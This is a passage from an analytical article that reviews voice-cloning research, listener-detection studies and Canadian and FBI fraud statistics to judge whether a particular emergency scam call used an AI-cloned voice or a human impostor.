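| *RSE-TTS* (2026) | Cosine similarity, 30 speakers | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) | Listeners' ratings of similarity | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 |

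The rows use different systems, voices and scales, so only the trend within each row is meaningful. Scores rise with longer samples in all three. Part of VALL-E's rise is probably an effect of the measurement, because pairs of real recordings also scored higher with longer samples, from 0.546 at three seconds to 0.620 at ten.

*RSE-TTS* is better evidence that extra speech helps, because it compares every clone with a separate recording of the same speaker. Going from 3 to 12 seconds of speech improved the score for 28 of the 30 speakers, and going to 24 seconds improved it for all 30. The experiment may overstate how well the short samples work, because the system also used a speaker embedding that the researchers always computed from the full 24 seconds.

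The broadest comparison, *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 cloning models. It found that similarity rises fastest as the sample grows from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, which is close to Arnett's figure. Stronger models kept improving after that, though more slowly, while some weaker ones gained little even from long samples. Saygili and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 30 seconds, but listeners' ratings in *MambaVoiceCloning* had levelled off by about 6 to 8 seconds, so no single threshold holds for every system.

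*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent benefit from longer samples and concluded that clear, natural, continuous speech mattered more than duration. The researchers made some samples by joining or cutting recordings, which introduced unnatural breaks, so the experiment is a poor test of length alone. It does show that the usefulness of ten seconds of speech can depend on what is in it.

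A short sample can capture the sound of a person's voice but miss their manner of speaking, which a close relative knows well. Ten seconds of speech at an ordinary pace contains about 25 words, which reveal very little about how someone tells a story or reacts to bad news. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) increased the sample from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The score for the sound of the voice hardly changed, but speaking rate, emphasis and intonation came closer to the real person's, usually with the best results at around ten minutes.

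The caller chooses the words, which don't come from the sample. If the caller types the full name of Mike's sister, the clone will say it, even if Mike never calls her that.

### Noise, emotion and accent

Most of the figures above come from fairly clean recordings of people reading aloud. A recording from a video or a voicemail greeting may contain traffic noise, music or other voices.

Noise in the recording used to be a serious weakness. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) tested samples with increasing amounts of noise. VALL-E's word errors rose from 9.8% to 12.6%, and its similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.51. For the larger of the paper's own two models, errors rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%, and similarity fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. *OZSpeech* (2025) found that all the older systems it tested got markedly worse on every measure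 as noise increased.

*RVCBench* tested 18 voice-cloning models. With noisy samples, about half did not make significantly more word errors, but many lost some of what made the voice distinctive. Background speech degraded the copies more than noise did, and every model got worse as the speech got louder.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* tests real recordings with background noise, echo, or the muffled sound of a telephone. Its own system had similarity scores of 0.74 to 0.77 in all three conditions, with word errors below 2%, while one commercial service had similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers had no clean recordings of the same speakers for comparison, so they treat the similarity scores as a rough guide. Still, a poor recording now protects a person much less than it did in 2023, at least against the better systems.

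Emotion is harder to copy. VALL-E tends to carry over the emotion in the sample, so a cheerful clip would produce a cheerful voice, which would not suit a man who has supposedly just crashed his car. Newer systems accept written instructions about how to speak. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS followed 80% of these instructions in English, according to an AI judge, but that judge agreed with human raters only 70% of the time on simple instructions.

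Jin and colleagues tested how well the models convey emotion, using scripts from real scam robocalls. An AI judge rated how well the emotion in each voice matched the text. The models generally scored lower on the scam scripts than on ordinary sentences, and the scores varied more between models. This is a limitation for scammers, whose calls depend mostly on conveying fear and urgency. Saygili and colleagues likewise report that their model cannot whisper. A caller using live conversion can supply the emotion himself, if the software preserves it.

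Models also copy some accents better than others, presumably because their training data contains more of them. On audiobook recordings, listeners gave VALL-E's copies 4.38 out of 5 for similarity and real speech 4.5. On a collection with more varied accents, the copies got 3.81 and real speech 4.29. In *RVCBench*, samples with Indian accents had the greatest average distortion, and Canadian ones had less. Some of the accent groups contained only one speaker, so these results are weak evidence about accents in general. They give no reason to think that an Ontario accent would be especially hard to copy.

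### What a phone line does to a clone

A traditional phone call carries only part of the sound of a voice. It uses 8,000 samples, or measurements of the sound, per second, which can represent frequencies up to 4,000 hertz. VoxCPM2 produces 48,000 samples per second, enough for frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, so such a call discards most of the range the software can generate. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) analyses a set of recorded calls in which the band from 345 to 3,618 hertz held 94.4% of the energy.

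The missing range includes much of the sound of consonants such as "s" and "f", and some of the fine texture of a voice. Jin and colleagues passed cloned speech through seven kinds of compression, including a simulated narrowband phone line. All seven distorted the speech and made it less intelligible, and the phone line generally changed its spectrum the most.

A clone is not necessarily less convincing over the phone. The line removes much the same frequencies from a real voice, and a sister who often talks to her brother by phone is used to hearing him without them. The listener also can't hear any errors the software makes in the range that the line removes, so the software only has to copy the lower range well. Many mobile calls now carry frequencies up to about 7,000 hertz, which would expose more of a clone's faults, but CTV does not say what kind of phone McCaw was using.

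Some differences between real and cloned speech survive some filtering and compression. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell recordings of professional voice actors from clones with 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier used only speaker embeddings, even though these also matched the clones to the right actors. Removing everything above 7,000 hertz and compressing the files as MP3s left the accuracy almost unchanged. But traditional phone calls have a much lower frequency limit, so the result does not show how much of the difference would survive a call.

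## Why listeners accept a copied or imitated voice

Most people hear a good voice clone and a real recording of the same speaker as one person, even though many can tell the clone is artificial when asked to listen for it. Both findings can be true because judging whether a voice sounds human is different from judging whether it matches another recording. Recognising the voice of someone you know is a third judgment. McCaw had to decide whether she was talking to her brother, but most experiments test only the first two judgments, using strangers' voices.

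A voice can easily pass one of the three judgements and fail another. A human impostor sounds human but may sound nothing like the relative. A ready-made AI voice can sound human without matching anybody. A clone can have the right person's voice but a slightly mechanical delivery, which a worried sister might put down to a bad line or a broken nose.

### Matching a clone to a real speaker

The most useful test of how well voice clones match real people comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). In the study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips always contained different words, and the listeners did not know that some of the voices were synthetic. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, giving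 it each speaker's recordings of just two prompts.

The median listener judged a real clip and a clone of the same speaker to be one person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker. The figure was 11% for two different speakers, even though the researchers had paired each speaker with the most similar voice in their collection.

The 11% gives a rough idea of how often a human impostor could succeed by luck. A stranger who happened to sound a bit like Mike would usually fail if the listener had only the voice to judge by. But a quarter of the listeners accepted 22% or more of these mismatched pairs, even though the speakers were not trying to imitate anyone. A group that phones many homes can also fail in most of them and still deceive some people.

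### Telling a human voice from a synthetic one

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 other listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So people often recognized these clones as AI-generated, although the other group had mostly matched them to the right speaker.

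Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether AI voices now seem more human than real ones, as other researchers had found for AI-generated faces. In one experiment, 50 native English speakers living in the UK heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people. The listeners could hardly tell the two apart, calling the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference small enough to be chance.

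To separate this ability from a general habit of answering "human", the researchers used a measure written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

- H is the share of real voices that listeners called human.
- F is the share of AI voices that they called human.
- z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Shares of 62% and 58% give a d′ of 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. A d′ of zero would mean that listeners could not tell the voices apart. Lavan and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.30 for ready-made AI voices that copied no particular person, so listeners could usually pick those out.

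Both teams used ElevenLabs' software, but Lavan and colleagues gave it about four minutes of each person's speech. They also regenerated sentences with obvious faults and removed breaths and other noises from both the real and cloned recordings. These differences probably explain why their clones did better.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger test, run as an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 73% in the earlier study to 64%, which suggests that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. Many of the fakes came from older systems, and players spotted only 61% of the fakes from commercial services.

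| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices accepted as human | Real voices accepted as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with ready-made AI voices added | 50 | 70% (clones only) | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

Practice helps listeners detect synthetic speech a little at most. Players in Müller and Choong's game scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%. However, the people who kept playing may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

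Only one of these experiments used the words of a scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 openings of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes and prizes. AI voices read half of them and humans read the other half, with the same "uhs" and "ums" scripted for both. The listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. A score that far below chance would mean that they heard a difference but misinterpreted it. However, with only two human readers and two AI voices, the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The AI voices were also ready-made, not imitations of anyone the listeners knew.

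### Recognising someone you know

A sister who has heard her brother's voice for years should be harder to fool than a volunteer who has heard a stranger's for five seconds. *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally-familiar voices* (Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022) reports that people recognised their romantic partner's voice much better than a voice they had learned in the laboratory, even when the speech was distorted or the sound contained no words. People also recognise voices they know personally well when the speaker sounds different from one occasion to the next, according to *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025).

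The ability to recognise a familiar voice may help a scammer as well as hinder him. A brother sounds different when he is ill, exhausted or crying, and someone who can still recognise him has learned that a difference doesn't always mean the speaker is a stranger.

People who know a voice react differently from strangers to a clone of it. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the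 real person. Friends evidently notice how accurate a copy is. But they knew they were rating voices for a study, so the result does not show how many would have mistaken the clone for their friend on the phone.

An older experiment came closer to that question. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned the voice of a university professor whom their listeners knew. According to a review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), only 37% of answers were correct. The listeners could choose from five answers, including "rather fake" and "no idea", so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two. People also usually know a professor's voice less well than a brother's. Still, the result shows that people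 who have some acquaintance with a voice can fail to detect a copy of it, even one made with the software of 2021, which was far worse than what is available now.

Even a good copy of a voice may convey emotion less clearly than the real one. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Mandarin speakers recognised emotions faster and more accurately from human speech than from AI speech, in tests with familiar and unfamiliar voices. But in an emergency scam, the listener already knows from the story what the caller is supposed to be feeling.

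### A few words or a cry for help

Recognition gets much worse when the listener hears only a word or two. For *Common-sense beliefs, recognition and the identification of familiar and unfamiliar speakers*, Yarmey (2004) played people short recordings of strangers and of people they knew. He told the listeners not to guess and asked them to decide whether the speaker was familiar, then name the person if they could.

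When listeners thought they knew the speaker, they gave the right name only about half the time for "hello", "help me" and laughter, and less than 30% of the time for other sounds, including moans, coughs and sighs. They also sometimes mistook a stranger for somebody they knew, and in those cases they put a name to 22% to 30% of the sounds. Their confidence was seldom a good guide to their accuracy. Yarmey asked a separate group to predict how well the listeners would do, and their predictions were generally unrealistic.

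Whispering also makes a voice harder to recognise because it removes the pitch. People can still recognise friends from a whisper more often than chance, but they need to hear more speech. A caller who mostly sobs, or who whispers because a guard is supposedly nearby, therefore removes much of what a relative would use to recognise the voice. In McCaw's account, the caller spoke in sentences, so McCaw had more to judge the voice by than Yarmey's listeners did.

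### How expectation changes what people hear

Yarmey's listeners had no idea whose voice was coming next, while McCaw heard a man say that he was Mike. One way to see how much this matters is Bayes' rule, which combines what a listener already believes with what she hears:

odds that it is Mike, after hearing the voice = odds before × P(voice | Mike) ÷ P(voice | stranger)

A mediocre imitation can be enough to convince a listener who is already confident about who is calling. Nobody calculates probabilities during a phone call, but an example shows why. Suppose a caller says he is Mike, but the voice is slightly wrong, so that a stranger is three times as likely as Mike to sound like this. A listener who starts at even odds ends with odds of 1 to 3, and should think there is only a 25% chance that it is Mike. Another listener starts out 99% sure, because the caller gave his name and people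 rarely lie about that. After hearing the same voice, her odds fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, so she can reasonably remain 97% sure that it is Mike.

Experiments support the general point that context affects how people judge a voice. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 recordings of real voices in two of their experiments. Listeners called them human 81% of the time when the other voices were ready-made AI voices, but 62% when the others were convincing clones.

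People on the phone also tend to assume that they are still talking to the person they started with. In *When less is heard than meets the ear* (Fenn, Shintel and colleagues, 2011), one experimenter secretly took over from another during a phone conversation, and the people on the other end rarely noticed. Assuming that the speaker was the same let them concentrate on the message. When a man replaced a woman, however, 11 of 12 participants noticed, according to an article by the British Psychological Society. The participants did not know the experimenters personally, so a relative might be more likely to notice a change. Still, the finding suggests that if a caller played a cloned greeting and then continued in his own similar voice, some listeners might not notice.

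People can even mistake a stranger's voice for their own. In a 2011 study by Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues, *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, people spoke while hearing a stranger say the same words. They perceived the stranger's voice as a modified version of their own, but the illusion ended when the words they heard no longer matched the words they said. An emergency scam is a very different situation, but a wrong detail can also expose it. Ellsen, the Canadian retiree, became suspicious when a supposed officer got her nephew's name wrong.

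A human impostor can therefore succeed without voice-cloning software and without sounding much like the relative. He needs a voice of roughly the right age and sex, an excuse for sounding odd, and a listener who already has a particular person in mind. Neil supplied his son's name himself, and Flavin, the Pennsylvania grandmother, paid even after noticing that the voice was wrong.

### The California kidnapping call

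In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Arshad (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired US$5,400 to Mexico. The caller told her that her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

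The callers had first asked for US$20,000, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). "It was absolutely her voice," Del Mastro told an interviewer, referring to her daughter. Her daughter has had panic attacks, so Del Mastro knew how she sounded during one, and the crying on the phone seemed to match.

The listener had very little chance to detect a fake. The man told her whose voice it was before she heard it, the voice was panicking, and in Del Mastro's words "they just cut it off", so she could not ask it anything. A short cloned clip would work well under these conditions, but a recording of another woman crying might too. *Fortune* reports the use of AI as fact but mentions no analysis of the audio. Police in Martinez are investigating.

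*Fortune* also interviewed Kimberly Hyun, an assistant professor of marketing at the University of Cincinnati who studies voice and persuasion. Her research finds that people lower their defences when the timbre, or tone quality, of a voice resembles that of someone they know. A relative's voice "can actually trick you through trust," she said, and she recommends that families agree on a code word. If she is right, even a partial resemblance can lower a listener's defences before they have decided who is speaking. That would help explain why people listen to the rest of the story, whether the voice is an AI clone or belongs to an impostor who happens to sound similar.

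### Fear, age and a real phone call

Volunteers in a listening test are calm and know that their job is to judge voices. Barrington and colleagues point out that people in real situations may pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of mild distraction by asking 30 listeners to tell real newsreaders from clones while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate. But remembering a recent item is very different from believing that a brother is about to spend the night in jail, so frightened listeners may still be easier to fool.

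A noisy line might not help the listener either. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) describes a study in which cloned voices were easier to understand in background noise than real speech. A clone can therefore be understood on a bad connection, though that doesn't make it convincing.

The evidence on older listeners is thin and mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners from 18 to 77, but the average age was 35. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend either, although their chart of accuracy by age stops at 49. Lavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults were worse at detecting AI speech and thought it sounded more natural. Some older people doubt that the danger applies to them. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes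 focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, one of whom "couldn't believe" that they would fall for a fake voice.

None of these experiments tested unexpected phone calls in which a copy of a relative's voice said that the relative was in trouble. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, and without one nobody can calculate the percentage chance that a sister would believe the call.

Unlike someone hearing a recording, a listener on a phone call can ask questions. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found that the median score for telling real voices from clones was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for spontaneous speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. McCaw had little opportunity to do that before the supposed lawyer took over.

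## Whether this call used AI, and how often such calls do

Only the people who called McCaw know whether they used AI. Either a voice clone or a human impostor would explain what she heard. Nobody publishes a count of emergency scams that used a voice clone, so there is no reliable general rate to apply to her case.

AI can also help a scammer without producing the voice. The City of Winnipeg warned in March 2026 that scammers use AI to collect names, addresses and other public details about their targets. McCaw's callers could have used AI to find out that she had a brother called Mike, and then had a man speak to her in his own voice.

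### The case for a voice clone

In a 2023 interview with AARP, Jonathan Anderson described using a commercial service to clone the interviewer's voice. He said the service cost US$5 a month. McCaw's callers asked for $6,000 in their first demand. Anderson was more cautious about whether criminals in Canada were using such services. He said some victims "at least claim" to have heard a grandchild's voice, and that he could well believe it because the tools were so easy to get.

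McCaw's account of how the call began also fits a clone, because she says the caller gave Mike's name himself. She told CP24 that the voice sounded like someone she knew when she picked up, which suggests it seemed familiar before she heard about any accident. However, the caller gave the name almost immediately, and a week later anyone would find it hard to remember whether they recognized the voice before or after hearing the name.

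Police and regulators have warned about cloned voices for more than three years, but their warnings mostly describe what criminals can do. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in March 2023 that a scammer "could" clone a relative's voice. The RCMP writes that the voice in such a call "may be altered", "likely" with the help of AI.

Arnett, the cybersecurity expert CTV quoted, said that voice cloning was becoming a popular way to scam people. Jeff Horncastle, a spokesperson for the CAFC, said that AI was "playing a huge role in fraud", according to Cyber-Seniors' *How Canadian seniors can stay ahead of cyber scams*. Both work with fraud every day and may well be right, but neither statement includes a figure. The CBC story *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest* also reports that AI impersonation seems to be happening more often, based on anecdotes from investigators and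 officials at a fraud conference in 2024.

### The case for a human impostor

An impostor can make this kind of call without software or a recording of Mike. Chris Lynam, then head of the CAFC, said in a February 2023 RCMP news release that fraudsters could be convincing with new technology or with "just a script and a phone". According to the release, they cold-call seniors on landlines. McCaw's callers used a script that was already old. It included a broken nose, which would have helped explain any difference between the caller's voice and her brother's.

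An impostor is better suited to cold calling than a cloned voice because cloning takes preparation. Suppose a cold call takes three minutes, and finding a relative, a recording of his voice and the right phone number takes another 30. A group could make 11 cold calls in the time it takes to make one cloned call. Cloning would then be worthwhile only if it worked more than 11 times as often or brought in larger payments.

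Those figures are invented, and AI may be reducing preparation time. Cyber-Seniors describes scammers using AI for large campaigns and for attacks based on personal data from social media. If software could cut the 30 minutes of preparation to one, a cloned call would need to succeed only a third more often than a cold call.

Some victims say the caller imitated more than the sound of the voice. A man from Vaughan, Ontario, whom CTV called Sam, lost $8,000 to a caller posing as a friend he was planning to go fishing with. Sam said the caller's mannerisms were "identical" too, according to CTV News' *Ontario man out $8K in scam that uses AI to mimic voices*. In the Montreal area, a caller posing as a 73-year-old woman's grandson switched between English and Italian, as her grandson does with her, and called her "nonna", according to CTV News' *'The voice was almost identical'*.

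These details are weaker evidence of a clone than they seem. A short recording usually captures a person's manner of speaking less well than the sound of the voice, and the caller chooses the words. Someone had to learn beforehand that the grandson spoke Italian to his grandmother, or guess it from the way she spoke, but an impostor could have done either without a clone. Sam may also have heard mannerisms because he expected to.

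Without a recording of McCaw's call, the evidence for a clone consists of her impression of the voice, the name, and what people generally know about the technology. The lack of a recording does not favour either explanation.

### How much McCaw's description of the voice adds

Bayes' rule can show how much McCaw's statement that the caller sounded like her brother should change the estimate. The figures in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

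- Before considering what the victim said about the voice, assume a probability of 0.3 that a paid emergency scam used a clone. This starting figure is called the prior.
- Assume that 95% of paying victims of clones say "it sounded like him".
- Assume that 80% of paying victims of human impostors say the same.

The probability of a clone, given that the victim says this, is

P(clone | "it sounded like him") = (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 0.285 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.34

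The statement raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34, because most people who pay an impostor would say the same thing. Someone who thinks the voice is wrong will usually hang up, and then has no loss to describe to a reporter. The 80% figure isn't higher because some people pay despite noticing a difference, as Flavin, the Pennsylvania grandmother, did. Reporters probably narrow the group further by choosing victims who say the voice was perfect, since they make a better story about AI.

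The result would be very different if everyone who received a call described the voice, including those who hung up. Suppose cloned voices sounded right to 60% of all listeners and impostors to 5%. With the same prior of 0.3, "it sounded like him" would raise the probability of a clone to about 0.84. McCaw's statement is weaker evidence than that because she was not a randomly chosen listener and told her story because she had been convinced and had paid.

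With the original 95% and 80%, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior:

| Probability of a clone beforehand | Probability after "it sounded like him" |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 |

The prior probability that this call used a clone has to account for clones being more convincing. If one emergency scam call in 20 used a clone, and cloned calls were eight times as likely as others to end in payment, then clones would account for 8 of every 27 payments, or about 30%. So cloning could be fairly common in the cases of victims who appear on the news, even if it is rare among calls overall.

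Other details of McCaw's call can also change the estimate. If callers with a clone give the relative's name first twice as often as impostors do, the probability rises from 0.34 to about 0.50. If impostors also claim a broken nose or a similar injury one and a half times as often as callers with a clone, it falls back to about 0.40. Multiplying these ratios assumes that the clues are independent once the type of caller is known, which is doubtful because a group that researches names may also write better scripts.

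Any probability from about 20% to 70% that McCaw's call used a cloned voice seems defensible, depending mainly on how common someone thinks clones were among successful emergency scams by the summer of 2026. CTV's suspicion is reasonable, but listing the case as a known use of AI would be wrong.

### The Crawford family's call in 2021

A familiar voice on the phone can come to look like evidence of AI years later, as happened with a 2021 call to Marilyn Crawford, an Ontario senior. The call woke her up. The caller said he was a police officer, and then another voice said, "Hi Grandma." She was certain it was her grandson, Ian. According to the CBC story, she heard that police had arrested him for stealing a car and that his release would cost $9,000.

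Crawford noticed that the voice sounded slightly different from Ian's, but she agreed to pay. Ian had not made the call. She and her son Kevin later wondered whether the fraudsters had used AI to clone Ian's voice.

"Ian" was much more likely a human impostor than a voice clone. Cloning was possible in 2021, when German researchers cloned a professor's voice, but the tools were much worse and harder to use than they are now. The details of the call also fit a human impostor. The supposed officer spoke first, Crawford had just woken up, and "Ian" said only a few sentences in the part of the call that she and Kevin described.

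Crawford was as sure of her grandson's voice as McCaw was of her brother's. If Crawford's caller was an impostor, as seems likely, a listener can feel that certain without AI being involved. Her case also shows that later news can change how people explain an old event. In 2021 most people would have attributed the likeness to a good imitation or to her worry. Once voice cloning was widely known, AI was the obvious thing to suspect, although nothing new had emerged about the call.

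### Reported losses in Canada since 2021

The CAFC's figures do not show losses to emergency scams rising as voice cloning became cheaper and better. Losses should have risen if cloning were the main cause of these scams. The table gives reported losses to all emergency scams, with or without AI.

| Period | Reported losses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4 million | RCMP |
| 2022 | $9.2 million to $9.4 million | RCMP; Sarnia News Today |
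| January to June 2023 | $9.2 million | Sarnia News Today |
| All of 2023 | $11.3 million | CP24 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2024 | $491,000 | CP24 |
| All of 2024 | Nearly $3 million | CBC |
| 2025 | No figure published; probably below $5.7 million | Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre |
| January to June 2026 | No figure published | Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre |

The two figures for 2022 probably differ because the CAFC kept adding late reports. The lower one dates from February 2023 and the higher one from September, when Sarnia News Today's *Losses due to Grandparent and Emergency scams expected to top last year* (2023) appeared.

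Losses nearly quadrupled in 2022. More than three-quarters of the increase between 2021 and 2023 had happened by the end of 2022, before cheap voice cloning was widespread. The Newmarket couple who lost close to $100,000 made their payments in the spring of 2022, according to York Regional Police. Some callers may have used early software, but cloning is unlikely to have caused most of the rise.

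In Ontario, reported losses fell in 2023 as the national total rose, from over $5.4 million to over $4.6 million.

National losses then seem to have dropped sharply during 2023. Of the year's $11.3 million, $9.2 million was lost in the first half and about $2.1 million in the second. The figure police gave CP24 for the first 47 days of 2024 works out to roughly $3.8 million a year. Losses fell while voice-cloning software was improving quickly, but this does not show that clones were rare, because arrests, public warnings or a move to more profitable frauds could have reduced the losses.

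The size of the 2024 fall is uncertain because the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's statistics include only processed reports, and it had a large backlog. By the end of January 2025, it had processed 50,676 of the 108,878 reports from 2024, or 47%, according to its *2024 Annual Statistical Report*. Of the reports from Canadians, it processed 52% in 2024, compared with over 80% in 2020 and 2021.

If CBC's figure of nearly $3 million comes from the same 47%, and the unprocessed reports contained emergency scams at the same rate, the full total would be about $6.4 million, still well below the $11.3 million for 2023. To match 2023, emergency-scam losses per report would have to be about 2.4 times as high in the unprocessed reports as in the processed ones. The CAFC says it processes high-value frauds first, which makes this less likely. But a loss of $6,000 or $9,000 is small compared with many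 investment frauds, so emergency scams may have gone unprocessed more often than the average report.

Changes in reporting could also affect the trend. The CAFC estimates that victims report 5% to 10% of all fraud. If a publicity campaign raised the share of emergency scams reported from 5% to 10%, reported losses would double without any extra fraud.

Based on the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's top-ten lists for 2025, emergency scams accounted for at most $5.7 million in losses and 1,093 reports that year, if the centre counts them separately. It probably does, since its 2024 report defines "Emergency" as a separate fraud type. The five frauds it highlights for the first half of 2026 do not include emergency scams.

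None of these totals separates calls that used a cloned voice from calls in which the impostor used their own. The CAFC defines an emergency fraud as an urgent request for immediate funds, typically from a family member or friend, so both kinds of call would count.

### How counts of fraud become counts of AI

Canadians lost nearly $3 million to all emergency scams in 2024, according to *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*, an article about suspected voice cloning. That total includes scams in which nobody thought the caller sounded like the person they claimed to be, so it doesn't measure losses to voice cloning alone.

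Two sources described the same Toronto police figure differently. On 28 October 2026, Talbot (2026), in *'It's very effective'*, reported an interview with David Coffey, a detective in the Toronto police financial crimes unit. Coffey said the force had received around 17,000 fraud reports so far that year, one in six of them about impersonation scams, in which callers pose as agents of legitimate organisations. That is about 2,800 reports. On 30 October, Blake (2026), in *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos*, described the same one in six as "AI-aided impersonation scams".

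Coffey said that AI was helping these callers, but he didn't say how many cases involved it. His example was that callers now know a person's name and bank, and perhaps the last four digits of a bank card. Someone posing as a bank employee doesn't need to imitate a particular person's voice, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often callers clone relatives' voices.

The interview also included a figure of over $50 million for losses by mid-October. Toronto Police Service's *Be Aware of AI-Powered Fraud* has a separate $50 million figure, which covers confidence scams reported over a full earlier year. Neither figure is a total for frauds that used AI.

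#### The FBI's AI figures

The most detailed official figures come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 "AI Related" complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of US$893 million. Earlier annual reports gave no such total, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

An appendix defines "AI Related" to mean that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels like this one. The FBI does not require proof that the criminals used AI, such as a recording or a seized computer. McCaw's case would have met the definition if she had lived in the United States and written in a complaint that she suspected a voice clone.

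The total could be too high or too low. Someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program could mention AI even if the fraudsters used none. The resulting overcount could be large, because investment frauds account for US$632 million of the US$893 million. But a person who hears a perfect voice clone may never suspect it, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved.

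For calls from supposed relatives, the numbers are much smaller:

| FBI figure for 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | US$20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | US$893 million |
| All confidence and romance frauds, which include grandparent scams | 23,159 | US$929 million |
| Confidence and romance frauds that mention AI | 626 | US$19 million |
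| "Distress" scams, the FBI's name for grandparent and similar scams | Not given | Over US$5 million |

Only 2.7% of complaints about confidence and romance frauds, or 626, mentioned AI. Each complaint has one crime type, so at most 626 grandparent-scam complaints in that category mentioned AI, and many of the 626 were presumably about online romances. These figures are based on what victims wrote, so the share of such scams that used AI could be higher or lower.

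The distress-scam figure appears in the chapter on AI, but the FBI does not make clear whether it covers all distress scams or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. The FBI received around 200 reports of grandparent scams in 2023, with losses of almost US$2 million, according to StaySafeOnline, a cybersecurity education site. Reported losses rose more than two and a half times in two years if both figures count the same thing, but the figures can't be compared if the newer one covers only complaints that mention AI.

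Some news sites have presented the link to AI as more certain than the FBI did. The FBI's report refers to confidence and romance scams with a "likely AI-nexus", but SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls this a "confirmed AI nexus". The FBI describes the US$632 million in investment losses as having a "reported AI-nexus", but according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, that sum "was confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

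#### Surveys and incident lists

Surveys give far larger numbers. In a 2026 Hiya survey reported by Moneywise, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. Hiya sells protection against unwanted calls, so it benefits if people worry about them. Respondents also had to judge whether a voice was fake. In Barrington and colleagues' listening test, people mistook about a third of real voices for AI-generated ones, so many of the reported deepfakes may have been human callers.

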